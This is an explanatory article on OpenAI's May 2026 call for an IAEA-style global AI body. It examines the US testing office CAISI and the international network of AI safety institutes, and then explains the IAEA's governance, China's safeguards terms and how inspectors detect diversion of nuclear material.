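# The IAEA model in OpenAI's May 2026 call for a global AI body

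## What did OpenAI say in May 2026?

Chris Lehane is head of global affairs at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 13 May 2026 he told reporters in Washington that a global body for artificial intelligence could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology, writes safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He said the United States would lead the new body and China could belong to it. President Donald Trump had landed in Beijing the same day for a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

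Developers train an AI model by running a learning procedure on very large amounts of data. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Training and running a model both take compute, or computing power, which engineers measure in operations or in chips and time. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the term applies to different models as newer ones appear.

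### The briefing

Lehane represents OpenAI to governments. Bloomberg called him vice president of global affairs, but OpenAI's own documents give him a higher title, Chief Global Affairs Officer. He used that title to sign a 26 May letter to the leaders of Congress about compute as a matter of national security (Lehane, 2026). The briefing took place at OpenAI's Washington office, and he mentioned the global body when answering a question about the summit.

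Eastland reported OpenAI's comments for Bloomberg in *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China*, which other outlets reprinted or retold. Eastland quoted only two of Lehane's remarks directly. Lehane said AI "transcends a lot of the prevailing or traditional trade type of issues". He also saw "an opportunity to really start to build something up globally" and to have "countries around the world, including China, potentially participate".

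The reporter paraphrased the rest, which was that the United States could use its lead in AI to create a governance mechanism, that the mechanism could look like the IAEA, and that a network of government testing offices was one way to create it. The phrases in the story's opening line, a body "led by the US" with China "as a member", are also the reporter's. In the words quoted directly, Lehane spoke less definitely of "something" in which China might "potentially participate".

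The paraphrase about American leadership is probably accurate, since Lehane himself used the words "US-led" two months later in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), a post on OpenAI's website. The paraphrase about China's membership is less certain, because that post does not mention China.

### How much the IAEA comparison can bear

Eastland wrote that the new organisation "could resemble" the IAEA, which includes China and sets safety standards for nuclear energy "to prevent weapons proliferation". The sentence ends with "Lehane said", so it is unclear whether Lehane described the agency in those terms or the reporter added the description for readers who did not know what the IAEA was.

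This matters because the description combines two separate jobs. The IAEA's safety standards are rules and guidance for protecting people from accidents and radiation. The agency works to prevent the spread of weapons through safeguards, a separate system of declarations, measurements and inspections for detecting the diversion of nuclear material. Either Lehane spoke loosely or Bloomberg compressed what he said, so we can't tell from the sentence whether he had inspectors in mind, only that he named the IAEA as a plausible model. The choice wasn't a slip, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the agency again in July, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

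The comparison has three parts, which imply very different requirements for an AI body. China's membership is the part that answers the question Lehane had been asked. It is a precedent for rival powers belonging to the same technical organisation, though it is little guide to what the organisation does once they have joined.

Safety standards fit best with the rest of his remarks. An AI body that set such standards would publish methods for testing models and thresholds for judging the results, and could let each government apply them domestically. Much of this work depends more on technical staff than on legal power.

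Preventing proliferation requires far more. The nearest equivalent in AI would be keeping certain parties from getting dangerous models, or the weights and compute behind them, and someone would have to find out who has them. Nothing else in Bloomberg's account of the briefing addresses this. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*, which retells the Bloomberg story, includes China and the safety standards but omits the clause about weapons, so its readers would have no reason to think of inspections.

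### The route through CAISI

Lehane said one concrete way to start was for the United States to connect its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, with the AI safety institutes that other countries were setting up. An AI safety institute is a national government body that evaluates advanced AI models, whatever its official name. He said OpenAI had already raised the idea in Washington.

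CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out its new duties. The office was to reach voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess the AI systems of "adversary" countries and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

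This remit is awkward for the hub of an international body. CAISI could promote common testing methods within it, and might even welcome them as a way to head off stricter foreign rules. But a body with real authority over American companies would conflict with the remit, because CAISI is instructed to resist that kind of authority.

CAISI was busy testing models, though. Eight days before Lehane's briefing, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the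 Claude models, had renegotiated older agreements. Participation was voluntary, and according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, every major American frontier developer was now taking part.

The international half of Lehane's route also existed already, in a modest form. Since November 2024, a network of AI safety institutes has brought together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. Its members share knowledge about how to measure what AI models can do. The government's announcement mentions no power over developers or states. Lehane's suggestion adds American leadership and a place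 for China, which is not a member.

China does have a counterpart of sorts, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, whose main function is to represent China in international discussions. When the paper was written, CnAISDA did not test frontier models itself, but several of its members did. Some of their tests resembled Western ones, such as checking whether a model could give advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work was sometimes unclear, as was the association's exact relationship to the Chinese government.

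So a link between CAISI and CnAISDA would connect a testing laboratory with something closer to a delegation. The two could not simply swap test results, because CnAISDA had none of its own. The link would still have some value. Singer and colleagues read CnAISDA's creation as a sign that Beijing will discuss frontier risks outside the United Nations, its usual preferred forum, and any network of institutes would depend on that willingness.

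The American side of the link has also weakened since May. The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. It does have a draft evaluation guide open for public comment until February 2027. The White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Foreign institutes would have to decide whether they were dealing with a technical body or the president's staff.

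### The call for required testing

Lehane made a second request at the briefing. OpenAI wanted the United States to require that government researchers test the safety of the most advanced models in a classified setting. This requirement would be American domestic policy and would apply whether or not a global body was created.

The case for secrecy is that evaluators can't tell whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a protected network unless they know what real help would look like, and governments classify much of that knowledge. In his July post, Lehane similarly argued that highly technical reviews belong with federal experts who have access to classified systems, not with individual states. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 already allowed testing in classified environments, and OpenAI wanted to make testing mandatory.

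This was a change of tone for OpenAI. In March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Lehane had asked the administration for a "voluntary partnership" between government and industry, and for protection from state laws that he said would give China an advantage. OpenAI still wanted relief from state laws in June 2026, when its policy blueprint combined a stronger CAISI with a federal framework that would override them (annotated in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). A company that prefers one federal examiner to fifty state regulators has a commercial reason to praise the examiner, but that does not make the proposal a bad one.

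The two requests are also in tension. The more testing the US classifies, the less of it CAISI can share with partners abroad, least of all China. Institutes could still share methods, or their verdicts on particular models without the supporting details. Bloomberg's report does not suggest that Lehane addressed the problem.

### The setting

Trump's trip was the first state visit to China by an American leader in nine years. Eastland expected rare earths, farm goods and the war in Iran to dominate the talks, and AI to come up as well. Before leaving, American officials said they would explore a regular channel for discussing AI with China. Such a channel would be much less than an organisation, but the plan to explore one made Lehane's suggestion timely.

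Alarm about one AI model also helped the case for talking to Beijing. In late April, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws in software. Bloomberg credited Anthropic's announcement with shaking up AI policy in the White House. A flaw in widely used software exposes users in both countries, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fox Business that the two governments might agree on new cyber standards, since neither wanted "rogue actors" to misuse AI. He expected the overall results to be "a little bit limited".

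Around the same time, a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models by training on their outputs. OpenAI was among the companies complaining about the practice, so Lehane was proposing to cooperate with a country whose developers, in OpenAI's view, were taking the company's work.

The administration had not decided how strictly to regulate developers at home. In early May the New York Times reported that it was considering a mandatory review of models before release. By the day of the briefing the draft executive order favoured voluntary review, and the order Trump signed on 2 June also made review voluntary, with a model's cyber capability triggering it, according to R&D World. Lehane welcomed the order but told Politico that OpenAI would push for CAISI to run the evaluations, SiliconANGLE reported.

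White House officials had already indicated that they would reject global governance of AI, and they did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on Lehane's idea. In late September, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) still reported the administration's public opposition, even though American and Chinese officials had by then held a first dialogue on AI.

### What Lehane left open, and what others filled in

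Bloomberg's article mentions no draft or position paper behind the remarks and leaves most of the body's design unspecified. It does not say whether the body would rest on a treaty, which can bind governments but needs ratification, or on an understanding among testing offices, which would be quicker to reach but easier to abandon. It also does not describe the body's powers, which might be limited to publishing standards or might extend to delaying the release of a model that failed them. The article does not mention inspections, funding or voting.

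The largest gap in OpenAI's call is the meaning of "US-led." It could mean that the United States convenes the meetings, as the United Kingdom now does for the existing network. It could also mean that CAISI writes the tests and others adopt them, or that the United States holds a veto. China might accept a US convener but seems unlikely to accept a US veto. The meaning also determines how far the body could constrain an American company.

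Later accounts added details that were not in Bloomberg's report. On 14 May, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, presented the remarks as a "formal multilateral framework" whose functions included safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and coordinating on high-risk uses. It cited Bloomberg for the framework, but Eastland's article contains neither the framework nor the list of functions. Two weeks later, the same newspaper's *AI meets geopolitics* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, said China would join as a "co-equal stakeholder", where Bloomberg had written "member". Equal status for China would come close to contradicting American leadership of the body, and Lehane is not on record as having proposed it.

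## What does the IAEA do, and what does membership commit China to?

China is a full member of the IAEA and has one vote, the same as the United States. Joining did not give the agency the right to inspect anything in China. China accepted inspections five years later, under a separate agreement with much easier terms than most countries get. The agency's work and the treaty under which other countries let its inspectors in explain why.

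### What the agency works on

Under its founding treaty, the Statute, the IAEA aims to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

Most of the functions in the Statute serve the first aim. The agency supports research, trains scientists, circulates technical information and can act as a go-between when one member supplies another with materials or equipment. The drafters also planned for the agency to hold nuclear material deposited by members and pass it on to approved projects. Much of the promotional work is now called technical cooperation, and it extends beyond power stations to food safety, nutrition and cancer treatment. The IAEA set aside €128.1 million for technical cooperation in 2025. World Nuclear News' *IAEA strengthens cooperation with China* reported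 that China was involved in 93 of these projects and in another 49 research projects.

The agency also writes safety standards, which cover working conditions as well as public health and property.

The IAEA's best-known job is applying safeguards. Under its Statute, the agency applies them to anything it has supplied or helped to supply, and it can apply them to any of a state's other nuclear activities if that state asks. Nearly all of today's inspections are done under the second provision. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

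The IAEA helps states protect nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage, but the Statute does not list this work, known as nuclear security, among the agency's functions. It requires the agency to guard only the material in its own possession. The help for states developed later, alongside a convention on the physical protection of nuclear material that China joined in 1989.

### Who runs it, and who pays

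The agency had 181 member states in December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Each can send a delegate to the annual General Conference and has one vote there. The conference approves the budget, admits new members and elects most of the Board of Governors. It needs a two-thirds majority to decide financial questions, amend the Statute or suspend a member, and a simple majority for most other decisions. It can debate anything within the agency's remit, but on many matters it can only make recommendations.

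The Board of Governors has 35 seats and directs the agency's work. The General Conference fills 22 of them for two-year terms, using regional quotas. The outgoing Board fills the other 13 each year. It picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced country in each world region not represented among the ten. China had 59 power reactors in operation by mid-2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA does full-scope review of China's nuclear facilities* (2025), so this rule almost guarantees it a seat.

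No governor has a veto. The Board decides most questions by simple majority and the budget by a two-thirds majority, so either the United States or China can be outvoted. These rules are an awkward precedent for the "US-led" body that Lehane had in mind, because the Statute gives no state a leading role and rests on "the sovereign equality of all its members". An AI organisation with the same rules could be based in the United States or have an American head, but the United States could still be outvoted.

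The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval. The Director General heads the staff and answers to the Board. Under the Statute, neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from a government or reveal industrial secrets they learn at work, and members promise not to try to influence them.

These rules don't guarantee that governments will see the office as neutral. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, was a candidate for UN Secretary-General in November 2026. According to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026), Iran had accused him of partisanship, and analysts thought China and Russia were unlikely to support someone so closely aligned with Washington.

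The IAEA has a small budget for the work it does. Its *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* lists a regular operating budget of €436.1 million, almost the same as the €435.8 million for 2025. The 2025 plan also included €160.8 million of work that the regular budget did not cover, so the agency had to seek extra contributions.

Even the regular contributions arrive late. In June 2026, Grossi told the Board that the agency could pay for operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) complained that more than half the members had not paid by then, including some of the largest contributors, which it did not name. A member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues, so a government can pay many months late without penalty. The agency was still operating in September, when Grossi opened the 70th General Conference in Vienna,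 according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

### Safety standards and safeguards

As Eastland reported it, the May comparison merged safety standards with safeguards, but a country can do well at one and badly at the other. An operator could meet every safety standard and still divert plutonium from a reactor's spent fuel to a bomb programme. A reactor could also melt down even if inspectors had recently accounted for all its fuel.

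The standards and safeguards also differ in legal force. The agency must apply the safety standards to its own operations and to projects that use its materials, equipment or other help. Anywhere else, the standards apply only if the state asks for them. A government can copy them into national law for its own regulator to enforce, or treat them as advice. Safeguards rest on an agreement with the agency that binds the state as a treaty does. If the inspectors find a breach, the Board can take it to the UN Security Council.

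The two jobs meet only when the agency helps a state with a nuclear project. Its inspectors may then check both that nobody is diverting material and that the operators are following the required health and safety measures. The description in Eastland's report would fit such a project reasonably well, but it does not fit the agency's dealings with a country like China, which builds its own reactors and has its own regulator.

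For such countries, the main safety tool is the peer review. A government invites a team of foreign specialists, who compare its practice with the IAEA standards and recommend improvements. The government decides what to do about them. China had a 12-day peer review in 2025, its first since 2016, when it had 32 reactors in operation. ExchangeMonitor called it a "full-scope review" of China's nuclear facilities, which could suggest an arms inspection, but the reviewers assessed safety and were not there to account for nuclear material.

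Some safety obligations do bind states, because governments have put them into separate treaties. The best example is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet government had been slow to tell its neighbours about the accident. Under the convention, a state must report an accident at a reactor or similar facility if the radiation could harm people in another country.

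China signed almost at once. In a November 1986 note, China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) added that China would voluntarily report other nuclear accidents that could have effects across its borders. That wording would cover an accident with a nuclear weapon, although the note does not mention weapons. China has rarely made the agency a promise that could extend to its military programme, and this one concerns only accidents.

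### The bargain behind the inspections

Most countries accept inspections because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Only five of them may have nuclear weapons under the treaty: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967 (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). All other parties promise never to acquire any.

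The others also promise to let the IAEA check their compliance, and each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in the country. In return, the treaty offers them access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to pursue disarmament. Several regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, including those for Latin America, Africa and the South Pacific, also use the agency's safeguards, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*.

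Countries without nuclear weapons accept a good deal of scrutiny under this bargain. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 182 of them had comprehensive agreements. Of those, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force, which widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. This extra access allowed the agency to conclude that all nuclear material in 75 of the 137 countries had remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude only that the declared material had remained in peaceful use, because it was still checking for undeclared material.

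IAEA membership, NPT membership and a safeguards agreement are separate, though most countries have all three. India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined the NPT, and their safeguards agreements cover only particular facilities or items. At the end of 2024, three NPT members without nuclear weapons still had no safeguards agreement in force, so the IAEA could draw no conclusion about them.

No inspectorate checks the other half of the NPT bargain, the promise to disarm. NPT members review progress every five years. The most recent conference ended on 22 May 2026, nine days after Lehane's briefing, and was the third in a row to end without agreement. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to a dispute about Iran, but the conference had already weakened the disarmament section of its draft. It had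 removed criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals, as well as a reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the treaty's five nuclear-armed members insisted on removing anything that would commit them to disarmament negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, said the five were wrong to assume that other states would keep honouring their side of the treaty if the five did not honour theirs.

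### China's terms

China made its commitments one at a time over almost two decades. The dates below come from the IAEA's record for China, except the NPT date, which comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| In force for China | Agreement | What China undertook |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | IAEA Statute | To pay its share of the budget and respect the staff's independence |
| 1987 | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | To report accidents that could harm people in other countries |
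| 1989 | Voluntary offer agreement | To allow inspections at civilian facilities on a list it draws up |
| 1992 | NPT | To pursue disarmament and not help other states get nuclear weapons |
| 1996 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | To keep its civilian nuclear power plants safe and report on them to the other parties |
| 2002 | Additional Protocol | To give the IAEA more information |

China had no safeguards agreement for its first five years in the agency. In September 1985, its delegate Zhou Ping told the General Conference that China would "voluntarily offer" some of its civilian installations for safeguards "at an appropriate time", but he did not name any of them. The announcement surprised the delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*.

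China then reached a voluntary offer agreement with the IAEA, the kind of safeguards agreement that all five nuclear-armed NPT members have. Such agreements let the state choose which civilian facilities to open to the agency. Under the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), China gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, which China may add to or shorten whenever it sees fit. The agency then chooses which listed facilities to safeguard and notifies China. It inspects only the facilities it has chosen from the list.

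Safeguards at the chosen facilities work much as they do elsewhere. China keeps accounts of the nuclear material, and inspectors check them with their own measurements. But in China the inspectors are trying to find out whether a significant amount of material has left a chosen facility in a way the agreement does not permit, while in a country without nuclear weapons they are trying to find out whether any material has gone into a bomb.

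The agreement lets China remove material from a chosen facility by notifying the agency, and safeguards on that material then stop. Removing it without notice would breach the agreement, and the Board could demand that China remedy the breach and could report it to the Security Council. But China has little reason to remove material secretly when it can do so legally by giving notice. Either side may also end the agreement on six months' notice if, after consulting the other, it decides the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

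The negotiators left these gaps knowingly. In the preamble, China and the agency accepted that the aim was "necessarily different" from that of agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. The NPT allows China to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors cannot usefully check that it is not making them. China's foreign ministry makes the offer sound broader than it was. In its summary of the country's non-proliferation record, the ministry says that China "voluntarily placed its civilian nuclear facilities" under safeguards, omitting the word "some", which Zhou had used in 1985.

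The two sides can use the agreement to meet safeguards requirements that a foreign supplier or another agreement places on certain material in China. The preamble also records a Chinese policy of selling nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on them. That policy may do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than the inspections inside China, because it concerns countries that don't yet have them. But it is a declaration, and the agreement has no means of enforcing it.

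China's Additional Protocol is similarly limited. China signed it on 31 December 1998, and its foreign ministry says China was the first nuclear-armed NPT member to complete the domestic steps for bringing one into force. In a country without nuclear weapons, the main gain from such a protocol is complementary access, the IAEA's term for the right to visit places beyond the facilities a state has declared. China supplies additional information, but its protocol has no provision for complementary access, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

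### Two arsenals outside the system

The United States also has a voluntary offer agreement, and its weapons programme, like China's, is outside inspection. The IAEA issues a single finding for all five nuclear-armed NPT members. For 2024 it concluded that nuclear material in "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". The finding does not cover warheads or the plants that make them, and the agency can reach it even if one of the five moved material from a civilian plant to a military one that year, provided that the government followed the procedure.

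Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that they must open all their nuclear activities to safeguards while the five nuclear-weapon states need not. Hiroshima for Peace reports that some of these countries have called on the five to accept more inspections to reduce the discrimination. Voluntary offers partly address the complaint by putting at least some American and Chinese plants under the same inspectors, but they don't limit the size of either country's arsenal.

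The size of China's arsenal was in dispute in the spring of 2026, when Lehane spoke. In April, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the country exercised "the utmost restraint" over the scale of its nuclear weapons and would never join an arms race. In May, the European Union's representative told the NPT conference that he was worried about China's "opaque nuclear build-up". The IAEA could not help settle the dispute, because China has never agreed to let it count weapons or visit the sites that produce them.

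China has belonged to the IAEA for more than 40 years on terms that do not restrict its nuclear weapons, and the United States belongs on the same terms. If both countries joined an AI organisation based on that model, each would decide which of its laboratories to open to inspection and could close them again after giving notice.

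## How do nuclear inspectors detect a diversion?

Countries without nuclear weapons, unlike China, must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then check whether any of the declared material has gone missing. Since the 1990s the agency has also searched for undeclared material, which takes different methods.

Inspectors focus on uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other, and getting enough of it is the hardest step. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes designing and assembling the weapon as simple by comparison. Both materials are also fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

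### How much material, and how soon

The agency measures losses of nuclear material in units called significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) puts this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The figures allow for waste in manufacturing, so they are not the physical minimum for an explosion.

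Inspectors must also detect a diversion quickly, because other governments can stop a bomb only if they learn of the diversion before the state finishes building it. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the agency's goals for detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

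| Material | One significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies | 1–3 months | Three months |
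| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For the most dangerous materials, the detection goal is longer than the time a state would need to make bomb parts. A state that took plutonium metal could shape it into those parts well within the month. This estimate assumes that the state has already built its workshops and practised with substitute metals, and it leaves out transport and final assembly.

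The agency still applies the one-month goal. According to the IAEA (2025), it reminded Iran of the goal for highly enriched uranium in a letter of 30 July 2025. It may allow itself more time in countries that have an Additional Protocol and where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

Some critics also think the quantities are too large. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. Inspectors would then have to detect the loss of 1 kg of plutonium.

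### From the declaration to the plant floor

A government sends its first full declaration within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. The accounts cover uranium only once it is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so they leave out mines and ore mills. The government also describes each plant's design. Inspectors check that the builders followed it and return throughout the plant's life to look for changes.

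The agency then divides plants into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves each area and take stock of what is inside. A state can ask for a separate area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and out of that step.

The operator records every change, and the government reports them to the agency each month. About once a year the operator takes stock of the whole area, and the government sends the agency a physical inventory listing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the listing as a complete, itemised list of the type, quantity, form and location of the material.

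Inspectors arrive during or soon after the stocktaking. They compare the listing with the plant's records, then check both against the material. They count and weigh items, measure radiation through the walls of containers, and send small samples to a laboratory for chemical analysis. In 2024, IAEA staff worked at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

Measuring everything would take too long, so inspectors pick a random sample. The agency calculates the sample size as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the number of containers, β is the accepted risk of missing a theft, and D is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wanted 8 kg would have to empty at least four. Inspectors must check 44 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, or 16 for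 a 50% chance.

A more careful thief could take 80 g from each of the 100 containers. Each container would then be only 4% short, which a quick radiation check might miss. Inspectors therefore test many containers with a fast method and a few with a precise one.

An operator could also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. To prevent this, inspectors sometimes visit several plants at once or arrive at short notice. For plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the normal notice for a routine inspection is at least 24 hours, and the agency can make some routine inspections without notice.

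### The material balance

Once the inspectors have checked the figures, they can calculate the central quantity in nuclear accounting:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 590 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. That is more than one significant quantity, but how worrying it is depends on how accurately the plant can measure its plutonium.

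At an ordinary power reactor, the operator can count the fuel assemblies, so the material balance should be zero and any other result needs an explanation. Material is harder to account for at plants that handle powders and liquids, because some of it sticks to the equipment or ends up in waste, and every measurement has a small error. The balance at these plants is almost never exactly zero, and it can even be negative, as though the plant had gained material.

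The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% when a uranium enrichment plant balances its nuclear material accounts. It expects 1% for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for a separate waste store.

### Why a yearly balance is not enough

Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to handle roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a 1% error, one standard deviation at a plant that size is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An honest operator's balance will be within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three.

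If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium over the year, enough for a bomb, the expected balance moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the shortfall exceeds 132 kg, they will wrongly suspect an honest plant 5% of the time and catch this theft about 6% of the time, so an alarm is almost no evidence of theft. A lower threshold would catch more thefts but also produce more false alarms.

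To have a 95% chance of triggering the same alarm, a loss would have to be 3.29 standard deviations, which at this plant is 263 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Half of that amount brings the loss up to the alarm threshold, and the other half is the margin needed to keep the chance of measurement error hiding it to 5%. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg, according to Lyman.

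More frequent balances help because less material passes through the plant between them. The plant handles about 154 kg in one week, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. With weekly balances, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg with the same 95% confidence, so they could detect the theft of 8 kg in a single week. Monthly balances would not be enough, because the smallest detectable loss would be 22 kg.

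A slow theft is harder to catch. Someone who took 8 kg over a year in equal weekly portions would remove 154 g at a time, again a tenth of a standard deviation. Adding up the weekly results helps with random errors, which partly cancel out, but not with an instrument that always reads 1% too high, because that error accumulates to 80 kg by the end of the year.

Taking stock of a large plant is also difficult in practice, because it means cleaning out the equipment and measuring what comes out, which takes about a week. Operators can instead keep the plant running and estimate what is in the pipes and tanks. The accuracy of this method, called near-real-time accountancy, depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

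At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, the operator and the European inspectorate, Euratom, described near-real-time accountancy as fully operational in 2001. A few years later a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting staff spotted the problem before the safety staff, who were relying on several faulty instruments. Nobody had stolen the plutonium, but a loss of more than 20 significant quantities had gone undetected for far longer than the one-month goal allows.

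Even a known discrepancy can take years to resolve. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Powder had built up inside the equipment, but the instrument for measuring it had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million on clearing out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg.

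Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought measurement had barely improved since 1990 because the expected error for reprocessing was still 1%. The figure was the same in 2022, but it is weak evidence because the agency set it in the 1970s and keeps a separate, regularly updated list of what good instruments can achieve. The examples from Thorp and Tokai support his case better.

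The agency has also missed its goals at other kinds of plant. In 2000 it fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2017).

### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras let inspectors rely less on measurement. After measuring a container, they can put a seal on it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they need not repeat the measurement. Some seals have a loop of optical fibre and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Cameras and radiation detectors cover doors and transfer routes while the inspectors are away, and some send their data straight to the agency.

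Seals and cameras detect movement, so the plant's 80 kg measurement error does not affect them. If someone carries a sealed 8 kg container out of a store, the broken seal or the camera footage will show it. They are less useful in the middle of a reprocessing plant, where plutonium solution is supposed to move and a small diversion could look like normal operation. A broken seal does not prove theft, because a worker may have damaged it by accident, so inspectors then have to measure the material again.

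An undated IAEA leaflet, now several years old, lists 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras, for material amounting to 212,814 significant quantities. This equipment depends on a lot of help from the host country. The designers of Rokkasho's safeguards thought the safeguards succeeded mainly because the agency, the Japanese government and the operator cooperated. Lyman doubts that even the best system would work in a country that tried to obstruct it.

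### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Better measurement at declared plants cannot reveal material that never enters the accounts. If a state feeds undeclared uranium into a secret enrichment plant, the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock at its declared plants can all be correct, and the balance will show nothing unusual.

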